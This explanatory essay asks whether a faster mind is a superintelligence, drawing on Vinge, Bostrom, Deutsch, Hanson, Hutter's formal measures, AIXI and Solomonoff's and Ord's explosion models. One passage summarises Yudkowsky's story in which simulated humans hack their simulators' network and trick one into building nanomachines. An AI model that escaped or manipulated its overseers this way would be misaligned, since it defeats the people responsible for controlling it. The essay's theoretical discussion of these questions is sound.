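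Vinge's account of how people differ from other animals partly supports the dog argument. Animals can adapt to problems, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the living world. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. That ability required a new mechanism, and making animals think faster would not have produced it, though the difference might look like speed alone to someone who only timed the results. But Vinge also predicted that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. This prediction is in tension with the dog argument, because running human-style simulations faster is what he called weak superhumanity.

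### Following a procedure and finding one

People who think speed is enough for superintelligence can argue from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of simple rules, and a universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can. A patient person with enough paper can follow the rules by hand, so she can compute whatever a superintelligence computes, though very slowly. In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant concluded from this that a mind of higher quality would just be a much faster one.

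Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to dogs in a half-joking recipe from 1997. Trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then upload the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer. The simulated poodles run up and down a simulated tape that holds the data and the instructions. Because a dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, the majority's answer counts, and any dog that disagrees with it gets a simulated electric shock. The tape might hold a general learning program or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

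Some members of the reading group doubted that even people could do this, because they make too many mistakes. One had emulated a Turing machine in a class and thought a huge team would struggle. The poodles' voting system is a fair answer to this doubt. If twenty dogs vote on each step and each independently gets 5% of steps wrong, at least half of them will be wrong about once in ninety million steps. With forty dogs, this happens about once in two quadrillion steps.

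The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the program, and in the recipe the trainers do. Bostrom guessed that a suitable program might be short enough for a person to memorise, but that person would still have to get it from somewhere.

Another participant in the reading group made the point by imagining that a Dark Lord gives someone a universal computer, faster than any that physics seems to allow, and that person gives it to a monkey. The monkey has a fairly good idea of what it wants, such as unlimited bananas, but no idea how to make the computer get them. The participant thought he would do better than the monkey, but he expected his own limits in choosing algorithms to matter a great deal.

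Speeding up the monkey as well as the computer would not help much. The monkey could type at random until bananas arrived, which would show that it had hit on the right program. But there are about 10^283 different texts of two hundred letters, and typing a million times faster reduces the exponent by only six. A programmer instead works out what the problem requires, which lets her rule out almost every possible text without looking at it. Another member of the group described deciding which procedure to carry out as itself a design task, with goals to set, alternatives to search and results to test.

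In a reply to his critics, Chalmers argued that intelligence does not depend on computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, yet their intelligence varies enormously. He was answering the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers could never give rise to far superhuman AI because they could never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers's argument applies equally well to the claim that a better mind is only a faster one. If the ability to follow any procedure were what mattered, Einstein would differ from his neighbours only in how quickly he followed instructions.

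The reading group also produced a practical way to tell whether a machine has become faster or has found a better method. Doubling its speed halves the time for every job, while a better method may cut one job from centuries to an afternoon and leave the rest unchanged. The test is imperfect because an outsider who sees only that one job will find it hard to tell which kind of improvement occurred.

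### Deutsch's case that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch makes a version of the universality argument that does not rely on people blindly following rules. In the 2022 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began with hardware, saying that a brain can run any program within the limits of its speed and memory, and that people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

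The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that people might be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch responds in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then in Deutsch's view Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is much like believing in the supernatural.

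The charge of supernaturalism fails because one kind of mind can understand an explanation that another cannot. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make the theory supernatural. To reject this comparison, Deutsch has to say that chimpanzees are not explainers at all, whereas people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that anyone can. He does say this, and he thinks the ability arrived in a single jump. But in the book he assumes the jump only tentatively, and his reason for assuming it is that he knows of no plausible argument for intermediate levels.

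Patel challenged Deutsch with the example of a cat that wants to get through a door. It climbs onto a countertop and jumps at the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a small conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees in an arrangement no wolf has met before, and the next wolf in the same position would do the same. He reserves the word "creativity" for activities such as explaining things and telling stories. This keeps a clear line between people and animals, but it makes it hard to think of anything a cat could do that would count against his view.

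Deutsch also told Patel that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect through intricate changes to individual neurons. He thought this would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside a deficient brain. The ape has less memory than a human, but he doubted that this would matter, since people use only a little of what they know at any one time. Deutsch and Vinge therefore agree that the right rewiring might let an animal think as people do, and that speed would not help without it. They disagree about whether further rewiring could do for people what this would do for the ape. Vinge expected that it could, while Deutsch thinks people lack only more speed and memory.

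Several contributors to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* sided with Vinge. One pointed out that nobody can wipe and reload a brain, so people may be stuck with built-in categories of perception or language. Another said that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and in that sense no computation was beyond him. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten a rule he could not have worked it out again.

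A defender replied that Deutsch never equates understanding with computing, and the passage about Rees confirms this. But if understanding is more than computing, the mathematics showing that brains are universal computers doesn't show that they are universal explainers. That claim then depends on the record of human science, which is impressive but can't settle the matter, because people can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

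The kindergarten example also supports Deutsch, though its author may not have intended it to. About ten years of learning gave the child what he had lacked, without surgery or a change of species. No dog has done anything similar, which is a good reason not to infer human limits from the dog's. The dog example shows that speed is not enough for some minds. Whether people have a limit of their own is a separate question, and Vinge assumes an answer to it in the fourth step of his argument.

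### Relativity in a day

Extra time would certainly help a mind that can learn as the child did, and Loosemore and Goertzel, whose AI physicist gets from school physics to relativity in a day, thought it would help a great deal. They regarded speed as the dependable route to greater intelligence because engineers had been making hardware faster for decades, while attempts to improve the mechanisms of thought might run into limits that nobody understands. An AI that found its own software too complicated to improve could still look for faster hardware.

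The relativity example uses a problem that Einstein solved at normal human speed, so a faster Einstein would solve it too. It gives no evidence about whether a fast human could solve a problem that no human at normal speed ever would.

It also matters who is doing the thinking. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who was 25 years older than Einstein, had worked on the same problems since the early 1890s and had most of the equations by 1904. But he explained them with the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and he never quite gave it up, although he lived until 1928 and had Einstein's papers to read. Perhaps four hundred years would have changed his mind, but his case suggests that a fast mind could spend much of its extra time elaborating the wrong idea.

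Chalmers stipulated in his original paper that speed was not intelligence, but he gave it more weight in his reply. There he imagined a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought it would be as far above people as people are above dogs, if not above mice. To fit five years into one second, the being would have to run nearly 160 million times faster than a person, and it would also have to do the work of hundreds of people. It would not have the project's factories, which thinking alone cannot build. Chalmers concluded that we can distinguish faster running from better algorithms reasonably well, and can then simply decide which to call an increase in intelligence.

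The comparison with dogs exaggerates the effect of speed. No dog could understand the physics of the bomb, however patiently someone explained it. People would be hopelessly behind the fast being, but in a subject they knew. They could read its report, check the calculations over the next few years and understand the result.

### Thinking longer about the same evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind could do with very little information if it thought much faster than new information arrived. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, either bright or dim. The flickers form a message of 4,194,304 binary digits, which takes about seven weeks to arrive. A second message comes ten years later. Each message is one frame of a film, sent by aliens in another universe who are running Earth as a simulation. By the end, humanity has worked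 out the aliens' physics, studied their psychology, broken into their computer network and tricked one of them into mixing the chemicals for a first generation of tiny machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the aliens, so humanity runs about sixty billion times faster than they do.

Yudkowsky agrees that a shortage of data would eventually stop a fast thinker, but he argues that this limit is very far off. Each new binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen digits could pick one hypothesis out of a million. No scientist comes close to that rate. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

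He claims only that it would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. This caution is necessary because near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is too little for a webcam to detect. A mind with unlimited time to think could come up with general relativity but could not confirm it from video of the apple.

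Events in the story follow the same pattern. After the first frame, scientists think for ten years and are left with two rival theories. One is that the picture is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it records a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a simple rule. The scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows of the picture and check whether the students' models predict the other 224, but they still can't decide between the theories. The second frame settles the question almost at once, and the third forces a major revision of the winning theory. By thinking, the scientists had narrowed the possibilities and worked out what to look for when new data came.

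The story doesn't isolate the effect of speed well, because Yudkowsky gives humanity several other advantages. The average IQ in his world is 140 by present standards, one person in a thousand is an Einstein, and the aliens are not very intelligent. The closing line describes the humans as both smarter and faster. Humanity also works on the problem as a civilisation rather than as one person. A hundred million more people are born to continue the work, so no single mind has to last even a hundred of the half a billion years.

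### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom can accept that a fast human has limits and still treat her as a superintelligence in the long run. He distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first creating some other kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. For example, a fast human might design a mind to solve a problem she could not solve herself.

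The dog has essentially no indirect reach because it can't design anything. The fast human's indirect reach depends on how much work it would take to design a better mind. If it would take one person a million years of research, she could do it in one real year at a million times human speed, provided she had the hardware and was still doing useful research near the end.

Discoveries might also get harder as she went. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader used four lists of important advances in science and technology to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so the overall rate of advances barely changed. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists produce far more than other scientists can read and most of it goes to waste. Other readers thought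 that earlier scientists had picked the easy problems. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment he published left only a harder one to do next.

The estimate is informal, and people tend to judge what is "important" relative to its own time. Still, the two explanations have very different consequences for an accelerated mind. A lone thinker avoids most of the trouble with organisation, because she always knows what she has found, but she would run out of easy problems after the same number of subjective years as anyone else. Her thousand years would then be worth much less than a thousand times as much as her first year.

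### How long a fast mind would last

Vinge wrote that a weakly superhuman mind would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", but he did not say what would go wrong. At the million-fold speed of his example, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. Later in the essay, he suggested that a mind that never grows in capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person after only a few thousand years, or about a day of outside time at the same speed.

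In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) estimates an even shorter life. He works out what an economy of emulated people, or "ems", would be like if emulation became cheap before other forms of AI caught up. He expects most working ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak productivity. Within a few subjective centuries, he expects them to become too inflexible to compete with younger ems and have to retire, usually to a much slower and cheaper speed. The table converts these guesses to real time, assuming "a few" means three.

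| How long a human mind stays useful | Basis | Real time at 1,000 times speed | Real time at 1,000,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 years | About the longest human life on record | 44 days | 1 hour |
| 300 years | Hanson's few centuries | 110 days | 2.6 hours |
| 3,000 years | Vinge's tape loop | 3 years | 26 hours |
| 57,000 years | Vinge's few weeks | 57 years | 3 weeks |

If Hanson is right, the woman with the accelerated mind who starts work after breakfast would be past her mental peak by lunch. By then she would have done several careers' worth of thinking, but that is far less than the million years she might need to design a better mind.

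Hanson's reason, which he gives in *Why Does Software Rot?*, is that systems that adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, software, product designs and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire answered with counterexamples, including the Linux operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote its core for one type of personal computer, and after decades of patching it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire says it has become more flexible with age.

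In reply, Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. He thinks Linux has lasted because its architecture still suits the job, so programmers could keep adding content. When a job needs a different architecture, they usually have to start again. By this reasoning, the fast woman could continue for a very long time within a way of thinking that worked. She would fail where adaptability matters, on problems that call for a different way of thinking, as Lorentz did with the ether.

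A commenter in *Can you think of exceptions?* rejected the whole explanation. Muscle and liver cells do the same job all their lives and still decline with age, so the commenter saw no reason why the brain should be the one organ that declines because of what it has learned. The commenter also thought that neural networks, unlike human-written software, show no sign of rotting.

If old people become rigid because their cells wear out, the designers of an emulation could leave out the wear, and the woman might keep learning for thousands of years. If learning itself causes the rigidity, re-engineering the cells won't prevent it. Researchers can't separate the two causes by studying ordinary old age, because everyone who has learned for eighty years also has an eighty-year-old brain. They could separate them with an emulation that learned but did not wear out, but as of late 2026 nobody has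 emulated a human brain.

### Starting again from a copy

Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which would give them a remedy for old age that nobody else has. When the fast woman grows rigid at 300, her employers could stop her and restart the copy they saved when she was 50. That copy would have the flexibility she had at 50 and the education that took her decades to acquire. Since running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, and her employers would have no reason to pay for an inflexible mind when a more flexible one is available.

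The restarted copy remembers nothing after 50. It can read what its predecessor wrote down, but it must relearn whatever she could not put into words, such as a feel for which approaches are worth trying. Hanson describes the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In his imagined economy, most work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the worker learns nothing from the task.

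Reading the notes also takes time, and each copy adds more of them. Suppose each copy works for 250 years and leaves notes that take ten years to study. The twelfth copy then spends 110 years reading, and the twelve together spend 660 of their 3,000 years on it. The twenty-sixth spends all 250 years reading. Good textbooks would delay this point, as they do for human students, who also start again every generation. But every restarted copy also begins with the same habits and is prone to the same mistakes.

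In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson suggests using fresh scans of young humans instead. That discards more training and brings in minds that differ from one another. He notes that generalist species have stayed adaptable over very long periods, although every individual in them decays. If the comparison holds, a succession of people could keep adapting for a million subjective years, and the sped-up entity would be a small society rather than one mind.

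### Three verdicts

The fast dog is not a superintelligence, because it lacks the kind of thought a superintelligence needs. Extra speed doesn't give it that ability, and it cannot build a mind that has it. This is true whether Deutsch or Vinge is right about people.

A fast human who keeps learning has a strong claim to superintelligence. Within a few real days she could know more than any person ever has, and on problems where she already has the data and can check her own answers, she could go far beyond what anyone else would manage in a lifetime. The dog argument counts against her only if there are ideas that no human could reach by learning, which nobody has shown. How long she can keep learning is more doubtful. Her claim depends on what she has learned when she gets a new problem, so it is weak in the first minute after the speed-up and grows only while she can still revise her beliefs.

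The fast human who has stopped learning is a very quick expert. She will answer before anyone else when a problem resembles those she already knows, which would make her dangerous to an opponent facing a deadline. When a problem takes longer than a day to understand, she is like a spur restarted every morning, with the same first thoughts each time. Notes would help her a little. A million-fold speed-up would let her repeat that day nearly 700 times in a real minute, but she would understand the problem no better at the end.

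## What formal theory says speed can buy

When a mind speeds up and the world does not, it has more time to think about each observation but makes fewer observations per hour of thought. Hutter works out the consequences by treating the mind as an agent, which chooses actions, and the rest of the world as an environment, which responds with new information. Suppose, for example, that a weather forecaster works round the clock and receives one reading an hour. The table shows what happens if she, the weather or both speed up tenfold.

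| What speeds up | Readings per day of her own time | Her own time between readings | Effect on her forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 | 1 hour | None, except that an outside clock shows them coming ten times as often |
| Only the weather | 240 | 6 minutes | Better informed, less carefully reasoned |
| Only the forecaster | 2.4 | 10 hours | More carefully reasoned, less well informed |

If a mind and its environment both speed up, anyone inside that environment who can observe the outside world would see it slow down. Hutter remarks that the people outside would look slower but not dumber.

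Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter compares it to working with slow colleagues who suddenly start replying promptly. The agent learns more between actions, so its decisions can improve if it has enough computing power left to process the extra information. Hutter expects a limit, because even instant access to all the world's information would not help an agent that had no time to search through it.

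If the forecaster speeds up but the world does not, whether she is less well informed depends on how often she has to decide. If she makes one forecast per day of her own time, each rests on 2.4 new readings. If she makes one per day of the world's time, she still has the usual 24 readings, and ten days of her own time to study them. Hutter allows for this by measuring performance against different clocks. A faster agent makes more intelligent decisions per unit of real time, and the shortage of information appears only when performance is measured per unit of the agent's own time.

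### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A program that computes the same answers sooner does not seem more intelligent, whether the speedup comes from a faster chip or more efficient code. But many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and keep improving it for as long as they run. A route planner of this kind might have a passable route after one second and a good one after a minute. If the driver leaves after one second, a planner that runs sixty times faster will give her the good route.

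The two planners behave identically when time is measured in steps but differently when it is measured in seconds. This is one reason Hutter finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Whether the planners give the same output for the same input depends on whether the deadline counts as part of the input.

Extra computing improves decisions only if the program makes good use of it. Hutter notes that in simple, well-defined search and planning problems, some algorithms would find the best possible answer with unlimited computing. In more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, they usually level off at a worse answer, and a faster computer would only reach that same answer sooner.

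### Games with a best possible move

Some problems have an optimal solution that more speed cannot improve. Hutter asks readers to imagine a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, where programs can easily learn an optimal strategy by playing against themselves. A program that already plays this way would make the same moves if it ran a million times faster, so this world could have a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

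Chess also has an optimal strategy, called minimax search. The player follows every possible line of play to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move best for itself. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, so a computer that examined a trillion per second would need about 10^32 seconds for all of them. A computer a million times faster would still need hundreds of millions of times the present age of the universe. Extra speed can therefore keep improving chess play for all practical purposes, although a ceiling exists in theory.

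Hutter also uses chess to show how the choice of scale can produce an apparent explosion. Suppose a program's chess intelligence, *I*, rises steadily over a year to 1, which represents perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, and the score goes to infinity at the end of the year. This is mathematically a singularity, even though the program has only gone from good to perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

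If intelligence has a ceiling, minds that reached it could differ only in their speed and the information they had. Hutter adds that if people were not far below that ceiling, they could record a fast society, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. He thinks it unlikely that people are so close. Even so, a similar test could distinguish the accelerated woman from a much better thinker. An ordinary person with the same education would understand a slow-motion recording of her reasoning, but might not understand one of the better thinker's.

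### A faster search and a better one

Between tic-tac-toe and perfect chess lie problems where both speed and method matter, and a simple search shows how they compare. Suppose a program plans ahead in a game with ten options at every step, and can examine 10^12 positions before it has to move. One step ahead there are 10 positions, two steps ahead there are 100, and twelve steps ahead there are 10^12, so it can look twelve steps ahead. In general, a program that can examine *N* positions with *b* options per step reaches a depth of

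*d* = log *N* / log *b*.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that picks out promising options without proving that the others are worse. The table compares a million-fold speed-up with a heuristic that cuts the ten options to three.

| Program | Options per step | Positions examined | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10^12 | 12 |
| A million times faster | 10 | 10^18 | 18 |
| Original speed, with the heuristic | 3 | 10^12 | About 25 |
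| Both improvements | 3 | 10^18 | Almost 38 |

Without the heuristic, the program would have to run ten trillion times faster to look 25 steps ahead. Every further tenfold speed-up adds only one step, because each new layer of the search is ten times the size of the last. With the heuristic, a tenfold speed-up adds about two steps, so a program that already searches well gains more from extra speed.

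The comparison leaves out two disadvantages of the heuristic. The first is that judging which options are promising takes time. If this made the program a thousand times slower, it could examine only 10^9 positions, but it would still see almost 19 steps ahead, slightly further than the program with the million-fold speed-up. The second, more serious disadvantage is that the heuristic can discard a good move, which the fast program never does, although it looks less far ahead. If the heuristic keeps the right option 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it keeps all 25 steps of the best plan is about 78 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability, the chance falls to 28 per cent.

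The heuristic may come from a programmer, or the program may learn it by playing millions of games against itself, which a faster computer can do in much less time. Speed can therefore lead to a better method, but only if the program can learn from its games. A program that can only search will use any extra time to search a little deeper.

### Smooth gains and sudden ones

A participant in the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book noted that greater speed shortens every job smoothly, while a better method can transform a single one. The participant's example was finding a network's maximum cut, the division of its points into two groups that has the most links running between them. Checking every cut of a 100-point network at a trillion a second would take about 20 billion years, and a million-fold speed-up would reduce that to 20,000 years. In 1995, the computer scientists Michel Goemans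 and David Williamson published a quick method that guarantees a cut averaging at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Earlier quick methods could guarantee little more than half. Someone who needed to be within 15 per cent of the maximum gained a practical method with that guarantee, without needing a faster computer.

Another participant replied that a better algorithm is itself a speed-up. For example, a simple program for finding duplicates in a list of names compares every name with every other, while a better one sorts the list first, so that duplicates end up side by side. Both find the same duplicates, but at a billion steps a second, the simple program needs about 16 years for a billion names and the better one needs about 30 seconds. Someone who saw only the results and how long they took might think the second program had a much faster computer.

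The reply is correct, but a faster chip and a better method speed up work in different ways. A chip that runs a thousand times faster speeds up every job a thousandfold. Sorting first makes the job about fifty times faster on a list of a thousand names and about 17 million times faster on a list of a billion. However fast the chip, the better method on the slow chip wins once the list is long enough. For shorter lists the fast chip may win, so which improvement is worth more depends on the size of the problem.

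Greater speed can also make a task suddenly feasible if there is a deadline. A million-fold speed-up would cut the simple program's running time from 16 years to about eight minutes. For a clerk who needs the list by lunchtime, that change is as sudden as one brought by a new method. Running time falls smoothly as speed increases, but the job goes from missing the deadline to meeting it at a particular speed.

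Speed can also improve the quality of results. The participant who replied pointed out that repeating a trial reduces its error. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred runs cut it tenfold. Repetition does not reduce a systematic error, such as that of a scale that always reads two grams heavy. Someone must suspect the scale and change the procedure to remove that error.

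Past progress in computing suggests that better methods have often mattered more than faster hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that in any field of computing with visible progress, new algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a new one. He was sure that this held for chess, even though people had spent far less effort on chess programs than Intel had on chips. If chips double in speed every eighteen months to two years, they become 30 to 100 times faster in a decade. His claim therefore implies that a decade of better algorithms usually helped more than a speedup of that size, but not that it would help more than a millionfold speedup.

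### Serial depth and parallel work

Yudkowsky also argued that speed is worth more than numbers because it increases serial depth, the number of steps, each depending on the last, that can be completed in a given time. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after it fires, so a chain of neurons can fire at most about a thousand times per second. A computer processor performs billions of sequential steps per second. Yudkowsky concluded that a second could be a long time for a machine intelligence.

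He wrote that splitting one processor into ten slower parts with limited communication never helps, and does considerable harm on many problems. The single processor can always imitate the ten by doing a little of each one's work in turn, but the ten cannot do the reverse when each step depends on the last. In what he called an informal ranking, he placed more minds below bigger or faster minds, and those below better-designed minds.

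His evidence for the top and bottom of the ranking is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. This is persuasive about numbers but shows little about speed, because chimpanzees do not think much more slowly than humans. He also observed that Earth's dominant species does not have the fastest neurons. This is weak evidence too, since the neurons of different mammals run at broadly similar speeds and no million-fold difference has ever evolved. He nevertheless stated flatly that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

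Yudkowsky's *New report*, an online outline of the same work, uses a chess game to illustrate how little adding people can help. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and he won. One commenter on the outline explained that a person who joined such a team would mostly consider moves that others had already considered. Another guessed that small teams scale fairly well up to about five people. But Kasparov had the same time for each move as his opponents, and he was a much stronger player than almost all of them. His victory shows that a crowd is a poor substitute for skill, but it doesn't show how an average player would have done with a million times as long to think.

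### Intelligence without a clock

A formal measure of intelligence could settle whether speed counts, at least for people who accept the measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

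Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
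- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, which lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. This favours agents that try simple explanations first.

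Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Two heads then come up in 64 per cent of throws and one head in 32 per cent, so a player who notices the bias and changes her guess wins twice as often as one who keeps guessing one head. Adapting therefore raises an agent's score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the program learns a little in almost every environment while Deep Blue only plays chess.

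The formula has no term for computing time. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that took a century over each guess would score the same as one that made the same guesses in a microsecond. Legg and Hutter left out computing time deliberately. They write that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough, however wasteful it was. They also reject definitions that include limited resources, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. They argue that the definition need not include such limits if they are unavoidable, and that if someone found a way round them, it would be odd to deny that the powerful machines that followed were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level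 abilities more intelligent than a human because it had a smaller brain.

On this measure the accelerated woman scores the same as before, as long as her responses stay the same. But suppose the environment demands an action every second. At a million times normal speed, she has more than eleven days of her own time for each action, and she will often choose differently. That makes her a different agent *π* in the formula, probably with a higher score. The measure therefore counts speed only through the better decisions it makes possible. Early rewards count too, so an agent that learns from ten throws of the coins scores higher than one that needs a thousand. Legg and Hutter call this efficiency with data and distinguish it from efficiency with computing power.

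The measure is hard to use in practice because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing *K* with a version that also counts how long a program takes to run. But that version would count the running time of the environments, so it would still ignore how long the agent takes to think. Scores also depend somewhat on the computer language the programs are written in, and changing the language may reverse the ranking of two agents.

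François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, proposed a different kind of definition in 2019. As Ord (2026) summarises it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so the measure is capability per unit of input. The inputs may include practice data, built-in knowledge, and the computing used in training and afterwards. The gigantic table of answers could do very well on Legg and Hutter's measure but would do badly on Chollet's, because all its ability comes from built-in knowledge.

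How a fast mind does on Chollet's definition depends on whether an evaluator counts the data it uses or the amount of thinking it does. Suppose a woman needs fifty practice games to learn a new card game. Her accelerated copy may finish fifty games against a computer in a second, but if the copy still needs all fifty, she learns no more efficiently. If the copy spends a subjective month studying each game, she might need only twenty. She is then more intelligent than the original if the evaluator counts data, but may be less intelligent if the evaluator counts thinking. A copy that cannot form new memories gets no credit for learning, however fast she runs.

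### Unlimited computing and the right program

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and works out which action has the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. No real computer could run AIXI, because its calculations are infinite.

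AIXI is the strongest formal support for the view that computing power is what matters, since it uses unlimited computing to make the best possible decisions. But this result depends on AIXI's program as well as its computing power. A route planner with infinite computing would find perfect routes and do nothing else. AIXI also has to wait for evidence. At the first throw of two unfamiliar coins, no amount of calculation can reveal whether they are biased.

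Hutter admits that nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. They may be so far below AIXI that they could not comprehend a better mind. He also considers that they may already be near the maximum, since behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once an observer understands the goal. He doubts that humans are so close to the maximum but cannot rule it out. If they were, speed and information would be almost the only ways left to surpass them, and the accelerated woman would be close to the most intelligent thing possible.

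### The speed explosion

An accelerated mind could use its time to make itself faster still. Chalmers credits this argument to the computer scientist Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's equations do not actually contain a speed of thought. They describe two other quantities. One is *c*, the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with its starting size set to 1. The other is *x*, the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. If people spend money on artificial scientists at a rate *R*, then

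d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*.

The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

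Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive *R*. With *R* = 1, enough to buy a second community of equal size in the first year, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

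Solomonoff did not expect an infinite number of scientists. He wrote that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped applying, though he thought a hundredfold increase in eleven years was very likely. His critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That decline had so far depended on radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Scientists who could only refine vacuum tubes would have run out of improvements, no matter how many scientists there were or how fast they thought. Solomonoff also expected this growth to come after an earlier milestone, a general theory of problem solving that would cover learning and the invention and testing of new concepts. The growth he described therefore starts from machines that can already adapt.

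The equations also rest on the assumption that two scientists achieve twice as much as one. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that one machine with twice the capacity would do better than two separate scientists, because "two experts in the same head" could share ideas that people cannot put into words.

In the later version that Chalmers discusses, the researchers themselves think faster. If each generation is twice as fast and ten per cent more intelligent, then after twenty generations they are about a million times as fast and about 6.7 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes "ten per cent" meaningful. The first generation takes two years, but by the twentieth the machines have two minutes to design a new processor, build it and move into it. They could perhaps finish the design, since two minutes is about two years to them.

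### Ord's labour explosion

Economists usually model self-improving AI with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^*r*, where *A* is some measure of capability. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* goes to infinity in a finite time. But the equation assumes continuous improvement, whereas real improvements arrive in steps. In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord proved that with steps, *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation time (the time each round of improvement takes) must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Larger gains therefore cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

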